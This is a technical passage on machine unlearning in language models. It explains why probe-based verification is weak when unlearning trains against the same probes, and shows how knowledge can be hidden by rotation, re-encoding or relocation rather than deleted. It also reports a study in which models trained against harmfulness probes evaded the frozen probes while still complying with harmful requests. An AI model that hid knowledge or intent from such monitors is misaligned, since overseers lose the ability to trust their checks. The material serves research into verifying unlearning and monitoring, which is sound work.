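# When unlearning is trained against the probes that verify it

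## What does it mean to train against a probe and then verify with it?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. People want it because European data protection law lets individuals demand the removal of their data, authors have gone to court over books in training sets, and AI developers worry that models contain too much knowledge about pathogens or cyberattacks. A language model stores what it learned from a text across billions of numerical weights, mixed with everything else it learned, so an engineer can't delete that knowledge like a file. Anyone who claims to have removed it needs a way to check.

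One way to check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model is to use probes, small models trained to read a chosen piece of information from the large model's internal vectors. If a probe finds nothing, that suggests the knowledge is gone, but the evidence is weaker if the unlearning used the same probe, or the same vectors, as its training signal.

### Unlearning and its benchmarks

The data whose knowledge should go make up the forget set. The retain set holds the data on which the model should behave as before. One procedure leaves little to argue about: discard the model and train a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, call this exact unlearning, and they note that it costs too much to be practical for language models. So researchers turn to approximate methods, which take the existing model and fine-tune it for a short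 while. Most of these minimise a loss with two parts,

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, the second rises as it gets worse on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

Three benchmarks are widely used. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. The task is to make a model that has learned about all 200 forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. MUSE tests the removal of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books and scores six properties, including verbatim copying, question answering and any sign that the text was in the training data. WMDP uses multiple-choice questions (3,668 in the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark*) to test for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity,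 cybersecurity and chemical security.

The authors in TOFU are fictional, so a model can't have learned about them from any other source. Researchers can therefore train a second model on only the authors in the retain set, with little compute. This retain-only reference model shows how a model answers when it has never learned about the other authors. WMDP has no such reference model, because nobody has a copy of the same model trained without virology. Researchers instead use the 25% that random guessing earns on a four-choice question.

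### Hidden states and the probes that read them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called the hidden state, which is typically a few thousand numbers long. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

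Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines a probe as a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$, the model's hidden state at layer $l$ for the input $x$, to a prediction of some property $z$. The experimenter trains $g$ on labelled examples, keeps the large model's weights fixed, and measures how well $g$ predicts $z$.

A probe family is the set of all probes of one form, and the simplest is the linear family. A linear probe gives each possible answer a score of the form $w \cdot h + b$, a weighted sum of the coordinates of the hidden state $h$ plus a constant, and picks the answer with the highest score. It can therefore only separate hidden states with flat boundaries. A small neural network with one or two layers can separate them with curved boundaries. So can a kernel probe, which uses a similarity function to compare a hidden state with labelled examples and gives more weight to the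 most similar ones.

A generative probe writes free text. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) build one by copying the model's output layer and attaching the copy to an earlier layer. They train it on 80% of the forget set's questions and answers and test it on the other 20%. At each step, the probe still maps a hidden state linearly to token scores, so it differs from an ordinary linear probe mainly in what it has to produce.

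The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state and shows which tokens score highest. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measure, Don't Optimize* that this method assumes earlier and final layers use the same coordinates, and that unlearning may disrupt those coordinates without removing any knowledge. They instead use the Jacobian lens, which first passes the hidden state through a linear approximation of the later layers. Probes, lenses, the output layer and the model's later layers are all decoders, in the sense that each turns hidden states into an answer.

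A probe's score means little by itself. Belinkov recounts work by Hewitt and Liang in which they gave probes randomised labels, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising, and nonlinear probes often succeeded anyway. Probes can also extract a good deal of information from a network with random weights. In TOFU, GPT-4 picked each author's name to suit the birthplace, so a probe could guess many birthplaces from names alone, even on a model that never saw the profiles. To count as clean, a result should therefore show that the probe does no better on the unlearned model than on a model that never had the knowledge.

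Doing much worse than the reference is also a warning sign. MUSE treats an abnormally high loss on the forget set as a privacy leak, because it singles those texts out just as an abnormally low loss does.

Researchers have long disagreed about what a low probe score means. Belinkov quotes some who took it to mean that the property was absent from the hidden state, and others who said it was either absent or present in a form that is not useful. The second possibility is crucial for unlearning, because it means a low score doesn't prove that the information has been removed.

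### Removal and suppression

Suppose a TOFU-style training set says that Daria Holm, an invented novelist, was born in Tromsø. After unlearning, the model answers "Bergen" when asked where she was born. Unlearning may have removed the knowledge, meaning that no decoder links Holm to Tromsø any better than it would on the reference model. Or it may have only suppressed the knowledge, so that the hidden states for the question still single out Tromsø but the output layer doesn't turn them into the word.

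Reisizadeh and colleagues use a short piece of algebra to explain how this can happen. Let $v$ be a direction in the space of hidden states along which the model encodes the birthplace, and let $W$ be the output layer's matrix. If $Wv$ has the same entry for every token in the vocabulary, then moving along $v$ raises or lowers all scores by the same amount. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the probabilities do not change. The outputs then reveal nothing encoded along $v$, however much information the hidden state holds there. Their theorem states this in terms of mutual information. It gives an upper bound on what the outputs leak, which depends on the output layer, and a lower bound on what the hidden states contain, which depends on the layers before it.

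They also give a small real example from MUSE, a question about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005. After negative preference optimisation, a common method that lowers the probability of forget-set answers, the model output 2004, but a generative probe at layer 28 output 2005. That could be chance, but the probe also output 2005 for the models produced by two other methods. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a starker result, in which a direct edit to the weights reduced recall of a memorised text from 0.978 to 0.000084 but left a probe for traces of the memorisation at 1.000.

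Questioning a model can reveal some suppression without examining its internals. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, use the example of the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. If a model has only learned distracting falsehoods, they expect it to answer, say, Berlin when asked where he was born, but to say yes when asked whether he was born in Rantzau and to pick Rantzau from a list of three towns. If the knowledge were gone, the model would assign about equal probability to the three towns.

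Suppression is always relative to a readout. The algebra above requires only that the output layer be a linear decoder, so it also applies to a linear probe. Researchers started probing because training on outputs could satisfy the output layer and leave the hidden states unchanged. When they put a probe into the training loss, the probe becomes the readout that training has to satisfy.

### Goodhart's law

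In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In unlearning, the goal is to remove knowledge, and the measure is the probe's score on the forget set. Gradient descent optimises that score by changing the weights a little at a time in whatever direction lowers the loss, and the researcher optimises it further by comparing finished models and keeping one. There may be two ways to lower the score, deleting Tromsø or re-encoding it in a form that the probe cannot read, and nothing in the loss favours deletion. The score may have fallen because Tromsø is gone, but nobody can tell from the score any longer whether it was deleted or re-encoded.

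In an early example, which involved no probe in training, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned a Llama 2 model to forget Harry Potter, using text with the specific names and terms swapped for generic ones. The model scored 77% below the original on their Familiarity metric, in which GPT-4 rates how well a model continues Harry Potter passages. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) suspected that the metric overstated the forgetting, since a high score requires exactly the terms that the training text avoids. When they asked trivia questions instead, the gap mostly closed, and on short answers the "unlearned" model did slightly better than the original. Linear probes also read the answers to easy questions from both models equally accurately. Although nobody had optimised Familiarity directly, the overlap between the training and the metric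 was enough to make the forgetting look greater than it was.

### How much training and verification share

It is useful to know how much a check has in common with the training. For example, an unlearning run might train against a linear probe at layer 20, on the prompt "Where was Daria Holm born?"

| The check | What it shares with training | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same frozen probe | Layer, prompts, family and the probe's exact weights | Tromsø now lies along a direction that those weights ignore |
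| A refit probe of the same family | Layer, prompts and family | Tromsø is still at layer 20, in a form that no linear probe can read |
| Another family, same layer and prompts | Layer and prompts | A decoder elsewhere in the model, or a differently worded question, brings it out |
| Another layer or prompt format | Perhaps the family | Layers, formats and families that nobody tried |
| A test that does not read hidden states | Nothing, unless training also targeted that test | A stronger attack of the same or another kind |

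A frozen probe keeps its weights fixed while the model changes, so a low score from it at the end is only a training score. The researcher trains a refit probe again on the changed model's hidden states, so it could detect information that the frozen probe misses.

The table's order is only approximate. Each layer of a transformer adds to the vector it receives, so neighbouring layers resemble each other, and a linear probe at layer 21 may well have more in common with the training than a kernel probe at layer 20. Checks can also vary in two respects at once. A held-out probe family is one that played no part in training or in choosing the model, and the second condition is easy to break by accident. Some audits use many families. *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, for example, gives its attacker eight kinds of classifier and reports the best of them.

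Tests that do not read hidden states include jailbreak prompts, questions in other languages, and rounding the weights to low precision. Song and colleagues cite rounding as enough to restore much of what some methods had suppressed. The most important test is relearning, in which a researcher briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks whether the forgotten knowledge comes back faster than a model would learn it for the first time. Song and colleagues fine-tune on questions about some of the forgotten TOFU authors and test on others, so the answers under test never appear in the fine-tuning data. They then repeat the procedure on the retain-only reference model and subtract its gains.

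Even a relearning test can lose its independence from training. One of the methods that Reisizadeh and colleagues compare was built specifically to resist relearning, so surviving the test is closer to a training score for that method than for the others.

### Direct and indirect coupling

The probe can enter the training in plain sight, with a third term in the loss:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \beta\, A(\theta, \phi).$$

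Here $A$ measures how well a probe with weights $\phi$ recovers the forget set from the model's hidden states, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that recovery. In this setup, called direct coupling, the probe's weights may stay frozen, or the researcher may keep refitting them as the model changes. Published unlearning methods, including Reisizadeh and colleagues', already put probes or similar readouts into the loss.

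Indirect coupling is harder to spot because no probe appears in the formula. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe a case in an edition of their paper that calls the method CUT. Its forget loss takes the hidden states of hazardous text at one layer and pulls them towards a shifted target,

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| M_{\text{updated}}(x) - \big(M_{\text{frozen}}(x) + c\,h\big) \big\|^2,$$

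where $M$ gives the hidden state at that layer before and after the update, and $h$ is the difference between the states for "You are a novice at" some hazardous topic and "You are an expert at" it. The conference version presents RMU (representation misdirection unlearning), which also works on hidden states.

To verify unlearning, Li and colleagues trained four-way linear probes at every layer on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that the method does more than mask the knowledge. The loss did not include those probes, and some of the probes tested layers that the loss did not target. But training had changed the vectors that the target-layer probes took as input, as well as the input to every later layer. The result is therefore good evidence about whether linear probes can decode multiple-choice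 answers, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge was removed. Li and colleagues also ran an adversarial prompt search, which failed on the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, but they used only one question from each of two subject areas.

The other indirect route is selection. A researcher trains many versions with different settings, probes each one and publishes the version with the lowest score. The probe has then helped choose the published model, even if no training run used it. Song and colleagues audited 398 public unlearned models from eight methods and found that models from the same method, with similar scores on their outputs, differed widely in how much of the target knowledge the audit's internal readout could find. Picking the lowest of a few dozen such scores would produce an impressive number even if the training had never affected what the readout measures.

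## How can hidden states defeat one probe and still carry the knowledge?

A probe that used to read Daria Holm's birthplace from layer 20 can stop working for three reasons even if the model still encodes the birthplace. The signal may have moved to a direction the probe doesn't measure (rotation). It may have taken a form that no probe of that family can read (a change of code). Or it may now appear only at a layer or under a prompt that nobody tested (a change of place).

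Small examples make each of these precise. In all of them, the label $s$ is $+1$ for questions whose answer is Tromsø and $-1$ for questions whose answer is Bergen, with half the questions in each class.

### Rotation

Suppose that before unlearning the hidden state at layer 20 is

$$h = s\,w + n,$$

where $w$ is a vector of length 1 and $n$ is everything else the state encodes. Let $u$ be a second vector of length 1, at right angles to $w$, and suppose for simplicity that $n$ has no component along either of them. A linear probe with weights $w$ computes $w \cdot h = s$, so it is always right.

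Training then changes the hidden state to $h' = s\,u + n$. The frozen probe now computes

$$w \cdot h' = s\,(w \cdot u) + w \cdot n = 0$$

for every question, which it turns into a probability of one half. A refit probe learns the weights $u$ and gets $s$ back without error. The hidden state holds as much as it did before, and only the old probe's weights are out of date.

The rest of the network can sometimes compensate for a rotation of the hidden state so that the output stays the same. Suppose the next layer multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $M$, and training replaces $h$ with $Qh$ for some rotation matrix $Q$. Replacing $M$ with $MQ^\top$ then restores the old result, since $MQ^\top Q h = Mh$. This is harder in a transformer, because all the later layers read from the same running sum and each would need the matching change.

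*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses the same algebra for sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few features. After a rotation, a probe with access to the whole representation loses nothing, but a single coordinate may lose a lot. Suppose the first coordinate holds $s$ and the second holds unrelated noise with variance 1. Rotating by 45 degrees makes each coordinate an equal mix of the two. Before the rotation, the first coordinate gave $s$ every time. Afterwards, its sign is right about 84% of the time, though adding the two coordinates still recovers $s$ exactly. A rotation can therefore defeat an audit that follows one neuron or one feature, just as it can defeat a frozen probe, which follows one direction.

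A frozen probe can fail even without a rotation. Subtracting $2w$ from every hidden state moves the probe's scores from $+1$ and $-1$ to $-1$ and $-3$. The probe then classifies every state as "not Tromsø", although the two classes are as far apart as before. Refitting only the probe's constant restores the correct classification.

Something similar happens in real language models. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning models, including a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed, against probes for harmfulness. When the probes were frozen, the hidden states crossed the probe's boundary, but harmful and harmless text stayed separable and the model kept complying with harmful requests. The training aimed to change behaviour, not remove knowledge, so the result applies to unlearning only to the extent that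 the geometry is similar, though the geometry is what matters for a frozen probe.

### Change of code

A refit probe recovers from any rotation or shift of the hidden states. Hidden states that still carry $s$ can defeat it only by encoding $s$ in a form that no probe in the same family can read.

Let $a$ be another quantity that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and has nothing to do with $s$. It could be any property of the prompt that the model already computes, such as whether the question ends with a question mark. Store the pair $(x, y) = (a,\ s \cdot a)$ in two coordinates of the hidden state. There are four equally common cases:

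| $a$ | $s$ | Stored pair $(x, y)$ | $x + y$ | $x \cdot y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $(1, 1)$ | $2$ | $+1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $(-1, -1)$ | $-2$ | $+1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $(1, -1)$ | $0$ | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $(-1, 1)$ | $0$ | $-1$ |

The two Tromsø points average to $(0,0)$, and so do the two Bergen points. A linear probe therefore has the same average score in both classes, whatever its weights. Cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, is convex in the score, so spreading the scores around that average can only add to the expected loss. The best logistic regression has zero weights and always predicts a probability of one half. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from hidden states, proves the general version for every convex loss and any number of classes with equal means.

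And yet nothing is missing. The product $x \cdot y$ equals $s \cdot a^2$, which is $s$. The next layer doesn't even need to multiply. A rectified unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and two of them are enough:

$$s = \mathrm{relu}(x+y) + \mathrm{relu}(-x-y) - 1.$$

The two units sum to 2 for the Tromsø points and 0 for the Bergen points, so a linear probe one layer later can read $s$ perfectly.

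A linear probe can reach 75% *accuracy* on this code. The rule "answer Tromsø if $x + y > 1$" gets $(1,1)$ and both Bergen points right and $(-1,-1)$ wrong, and no straight line does better. The theorem covers convex losses, and accuracy isn't one because it depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. Auditors should therefore state whether they tested "no linear probe has a lower loss than a constant guess" or "every linear probe scores 50%". On a finite sample, the fitted weights will be tiny rather than exactly zero, and accidental imbalances between the four points can put the probe's accuracy at 25%, 50% or 75%.

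The same problem affects AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that equal class means don't force AUROC to its chance value of 0.5. In the four-point code, AUROC stays at 0.5 because the points are symmetric. But suppose a single coordinate is always 0 for Bergen, while for Tromsø it is $+1$ three quarters of the time and $-3$ otherwise. Both means are zero, but AUROC is 0.75.

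A linear decoder with more than two classes can do better still. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a hidden state can hide a two-valued label from direct linear prediction and still leak it through a later linear classifier with several classes. For the four points, if four classes have the scores $x+y$, $-x-y$, $x-y$ and $y-x$, the highest score always identifies the point, and therefore $s$. A language model's output layer is a linear classifier with tens of thousands of classes. If its vocabulary happened to contain two spellings of Tromsø and two of Bergen, the model could answer correctly from a hidden state on which every two-way linear probe for $s$ learns nothing.

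### Change of place

Rotation and change of code both leave the signal at the layer and prompt under test. It can also go elsewhere.

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which adds a weighted sum of stored vectors to the hidden state:

$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \sum_i c_i(h_{\text{in}})\, v_i.$$

The value vectors $v_i$ are weights and stay the same for every prompt. The coefficients $c_i$ depend on the prompt and scale each vector's contribution to the hidden state. Suppose one value vector at layer 18 pushes the output towards Tromsø, and that before unlearning its coefficient is 1 for "Where was Daria Holm born?" Training reduces the coefficient to 0 for that question but leaves it at 1 for "Daria Holm spent her childhood in the town of". A probe at layer 20, linear or nonlinear, then can't detect the vector on the original question, because the vector contributes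 nothing to that hidden state. The vector is still in the weights, and the second prompt still adds it to the hidden state.

A probe can also miss knowledge that appears at a different layer rather than under a different prompt. If training suppresses the value vector at layer 18 but leaves a similar one active at layer 24, the layer-20 probe won't detect the knowledge, but the output layer can still produce the answer.

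*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result in trained models. When the researchers restored the original coefficients in the unlearned models' middle and deep layers, much of the knowledge returned. Restoring the attention states (from the part of each layer that moves information between tokens) as well brought back more, and the recovery score peaked above 0.9 in both models. They concluded that fine-tuning had left the knowledge in the value vectors essentially unmodified and had changed how the model retrieves it.

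Unlearning often fails when prompts present the knowledge in a different form from the training data, a problem that *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) calls form-dependent bias. Unlearning methods typically train on a single form, such as questions and answers, and the same knowledge in other forms "remains largely intact". The paper's tests used a benchmark of 200 well-known real people, and multiple-choice questions were the format furthest from the training data.

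*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests this happens because unlearning shifts the model's focus away from a few key words in the prompt. Its recovery method identifies the words that mattered to the original model and emphasises them in the prompt, without changing the weights. If that explanation is right, a probe that reads hidden states only for the original wording would test the case that training altered most.

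### Mutual information and usable information

A hidden state can contain $s$ in one sense even when a probe finds nothing there, so "contains" needs two separate definitions.

Let $R$ be the hidden state and $S$ the label, both treated as random because the question varies. The entropy $H(S) = -\sum_s p(s) \log p(s)$ measures the uncertainty about the label, and mutual information is the amount by which the hidden state reduces it:

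$$I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and a balanced two-way label has $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Mutual information assumes an ideal decoder that can compute anything.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal decoder with a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors. Each predictor $f$ outputs a probability distribution over labels, either from the hidden state or, if it ignores the hidden state, from nothing ($\varnothing$). They define

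$$H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](S)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(R \to S) = H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid R).$$

In words, usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is how far the best predictor in the family lowers its cross-entropy by looking at the hidden state. If the family includes every possible function, it equals mutual information. For the examples above, in nats:

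| Hidden state | Mutual information | Usable by the original frozen probe | Usable by a refit linear probe | Usable by a refit two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| After rotation | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| After the change of code | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

(The entries of 0.69 for probes assume weights large enough for near-certain answers.)

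When a network processes its input further, mutual information cannot increase (the data-processing inequality), but usable information can. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with the public key and unlimited computing power could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with any label, but an ordinary reader can use only the plain version. Decryption therefore creates usable information. The two rectified units in the four-point code do the same, which is why a linear probe can fail at one layer and succeed at the next. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise describes highly nonlinear encodings as potentially high in total information and low in usable information.

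Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a probe's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the hidden state and the label. If a probe reaches an expected cross-entropy of 0.5 nats on the balanced label, the hidden state contains at least $0.69 - 0.5 = 0.19$ nats of information about it. If another probe only reaches 0.69, the bound is zero, which holds for any hidden state. We can therefore conclude very little from a probe's failure, even though its success proves that information is present. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex.

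#### What the training loss can and cannot change

If the unlearning loss includes a probe that the researcher refits until it is the best in its family $\mathcal V$, the probe's expected loss is $H_{\mathcal V}(S \mid R)$ by definition. Training that raises this loss lowers $I_{\mathcal V}(R \to S)$, but neither quantity measures what probes from other families can recover.

Xu and colleagues tested this in fair representation learning, where researchers train features to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from an adversarial network. On three standard datasets, the kind of network used as the adversary in training usually recovered the least information about the attribute, and other kinds recovered more. All the kinds tested were neural networks, so the problem isn't confined to linear probes. The data were tables about people rather than language model states, so the experiment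 doesn't show how large the gap would be in a transformer.

Training may hardly change mutual information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights and smooth activation functions almost surely gives every prompt a different final hidden state. The proof shows that the weights for which two prompts share a final hidden state form a set with zero volume, and that a gradient descent step can't shrink a region with volume into a set with none. In billions of comparisons across six language models, they found no two prompts that shared a state. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the prompt from a layer's hidden states by trying tokens one position at a time until the state matches.

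If the hidden state identifies the prompt, it contains all the prompt's information about any label that depends on the prompt. Training would not change that, though the proof covers only gradient descent on the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The same argument seems likely to work for other smooth losses, including many used for unlearning, but that is an extrapolation. The argument doesn't cover weights that are rounded or edited directly.

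This makes it awkward to define removal as zero mutual information, because even a model that never saw Holm's profile gives her question its own hidden state. An ideal decoder with a complete list of authors and birthplaces could identify Holm from that state and look up Tromsø, even though the model doesn't know where she was born. Pimentel and colleagues similarly observed that hidden states hold exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence itself does, so the model's contribution must be to make that information easier to extract.

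Knowledge in a model therefore has to mean usable information, measured on authors whose answers the probe never saw in training and compared with the retain-only reference model. A probe tested this way has to generalise from some authors to others, so it can't simply memorise the answers. If unlearning moves the knowledge away from the tested site, the mutual information there is as high as ever, but a decoder may do no better on the unlearned model's hidden states than on the reference model's.

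### The insensitivity theorem

Reisizadeh and colleagues put numbers on the gap between what a hidden state holds and what a fixed output layer reveals. They start from an exact decomposition of the hidden state along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1:

$$R = r_0 + (\mu_S + \zeta)\,v + \xi.$$

$r_0$ is the average hidden state, $\mu_S$ is the average position along $v$ for questions with answer $S$, $\zeta$ is the remaining variation along $v$, and $\xi$ is everything at right angles to $v$. $W$ is again the output layer's matrix. They call $v$ $\varepsilon$-insensitive if moving one unit along it changes every token's score by the same amount, to within $\varepsilon$.

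They then assume that $\zeta$ is Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$ and that $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are independent of both the answer and the context $C$ (the prompt and the text so far). With $Z$ as the next token, the theorem gives

$$I(S;R) \ \ge\ \tfrac12 \log\!\Big(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad\quad I(S;Z \mid C) \ \le\ \varepsilon^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\mu_S).$$

$N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when $\mu_S$ is Gaussian.

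If $\mu_S$ is Gaussian with variance 4, with noise $\tau^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the hidden state holds at least $\tfrac12 \log 5 \approx 0.80$ nats of information about the answer. The next token reveals at most $0.0025 \times 4 = 0.01$ nats, at least 80 times less. Reducing $\varepsilon$ can make the second bound arbitrarily small without changing the first.

The proof of the lower bound projects the hidden state onto $v$, which leaves the single number $T = \mu_S + \zeta$, and computes how much information $T$ carries about the answer. In the Gaussian example, multiplying $T$ by 0.8 predicts $\mu_S$ with an error variance of 0.8, down from 4, which accounts for the full 0.80 nats. A refit *linear* readout can therefore use all of this information, unlike the useless information that even the reference model has.

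The upper bound comes from comparing two answers $s$ and $s'$. Their scores differ by $(\mu_s - \mu_{s'})\,Wv$. Softmax cancels the part common to all tokens, and no token's remaining difference exceeds $\varepsilon\,|\mu_s - \mu_{s'}|$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions, a standard measure of how different they are, is then at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2(\mu_s - \mu_{s'})^2$. Averaging this over pairs of answers gives $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$.

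#### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem's assumptions need some changes before it applies to a real network. A transformer without random components always computes the same hidden state from the same context, so $\zeta$ and $\xi$ can't vary independently of $C$. The upper bound also conditions on $C$, unlike the lower bound. If the prompt determines the right answer, then $I(S;Z \mid C)$ is zero for every model, including one that always outputs the answer.

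Both problems go away if we drop $C$ and assume only that the variation between prompts is independent of the answer. The same proof then gives $I(S;Z) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$, which is directly comparable with the lower bound. This assumption is still a strong idealisation, because it means that the hidden state encodes the answer only along $v$.

The lower bound is uninformative when the possible answers form a list, such as 20 towns. A quantity with only 20 possible values has zero entropy power, so the bound reduces to $I(S;R) \ge 0$. The hidden states can still carry the answer. If $\mu_S$ is $+2$ for Tromsø and $-2$ for Bergen, with noise of variance 1, the sign of $T$ gives the right town about 98% of the time.

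#### From the output layer to a frozen probe

The upper bound holds for any linear decoder followed by softmax, as long as the decoder's weights stay fixed while the hidden states vary, so it also covers a frozen linear probe. The probe's weights replace $W$, and its answer replaces $Z$.

A small frozen probe is easier to evade than the output layer. The output layer has a row of weights for each of tens of thousands of tokens, which is more rows than the hidden state has dimensions, so there may be no direction for which $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero. A probe with $k$ possible answers is insensitive to every direction that satisfies $k-1$ linear equations. If the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions, a two-way probe has a 4,095-dimensional space of directions with $\varepsilon = 0$, and a four-way probe of the WMDP kind has a 4,093-dimensional one. The rotation from $w$ to $u$ moves the signal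 into that space.

The argument does not apply to a refit probe, because the researcher chooses its weights after the hidden states have changed. $W$ is no longer fixed, so it need not ignore $v$. If the classes have different averages along $v$, the refit probe puts weight on $v$ and detects the difference. To defeat it, training would have to make the class averages equal in every direction, as in the four-point code.

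### Why gradient descent may take the cheaper change

All this shows what could happen. Whether training really hides knowledge when it could delete it depends on how gradient descent lowers the loss.

There is a fairly strong case that training against a frozen linear probe shifts the hidden states without deleting the knowledge. The gradient of the score $w \cdot h$ with respect to the hidden state is $w$ for every question, so the most direct way to lower the score is to push every hidden state in the same direction, which a constant vector added at one layer can do. Deletion would need a different push for each class, to bring the Tromsø and Bergen states together, and the probe's loss doesn't reward that. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* describes fine-tuning in which the loss on each token for a single probe is $\max(0,\,1 + z)$, where $z$ is the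 probe's score. Subtracting $2w$ in the earlier example produced scores of $-1$ and $-3$, for which this loss is zero. The probe then supplies no gradient, even though its scores still separate the two classes.

The retain loss probably adds to the effect. Thorough deletion risks damage on the retain set, while a small adjustment to where or when the model uses the knowledge may do almost none. This is a plausible conjecture. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* offers a similar one, that fine-tuning alters the coefficients in deep layers "likely because this enables faster adaptation" than rewriting the value vectors. Its experiments support the observation about coefficients but did not test the explanation.

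*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to examining the weight change itself, in small networks that learn logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring it back. They considered whether any random-looking change to the weights might be enough, or whether the new training might undo the erasure. They measured how much of the later movement in the weights ran parallel to the movement that had erased the clause. The fraction was consistently close to 1, and the unrelated training had pushed the weights back toward where they were before the erasure. That fits the idea of a shallow change, though a network of this size may be a poor guide to a language model with billions of weights.

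The case for a change of code is weaker. The four-point example proves that a hidden state *can* carry a label that no refit linear probe detects, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find such an arrangement. Unlearning also does little to maintain one, since the forget loss penalises the correct answer at the output and no other loss term rewards a later layer for decoding the label. Any nonlinear trace that remains after training against refit linear probes is more likely to be left over from the original model than newly created. The original model may have encoded the birthplace in several ways, some of them nonlinear, and the training removed only those that raised the probe's score.

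## What does the theory of concept erasure guarantee, and against which decoders?

Concept erasure is a simpler problem than unlearning. It edits a fixed collection of labelled vectors, such as hidden states, so that a chosen family of predictors can no longer recover the label, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Researchers developed it largely for fairness, for example to stop a classifier that reads biographies from using the subject's gender. It is the best-understood case of optimising against a probe family, and the theory is exact for linear probes.

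### Removing one direction at a time

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It trains a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the label, then removes each vector's component along $w$:

$$h' = \Big(I - \frac{w w^\top}{w^\top w}\Big)\,h.$$

The classifier now gives every vector the same score, but other directions may still encode the label. The researcher therefore trains a second classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats the process until no new linear classifier is more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

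They tested INLP on GloVe, which assigns one fixed vector to each English word, using the 7,500 most male-associated and the 7,500 most female-associated words. Before erasure, a linear classifier separated the two groups with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The researchers expected this because INLP only targets linear predictors. However, a kernel classifier with the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, which is also nonlinear, scored at chance, so an auditor who tried only that classifier would have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone.

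INLP can also remove far more than it needs to. Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates, $h = (s + m,\ m)$, where $s$ is $+1$ for Tromsø and $-1$ for Bergen as before, and $m$ is unrelated Gaussian information with variance 4. The best linear classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives $s$ exactly, so its weights are $(1,-1)$. Projecting out that direction leaves

$$h' = \big(\tfrac{s}{2} + m,\ \tfrac{s}{2} + m\big),$$

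from which a refit linear classifier still gets the town right about 60% of the time. A second round removes the remaining direction, and with it all of $m$.

### Erasure as a game

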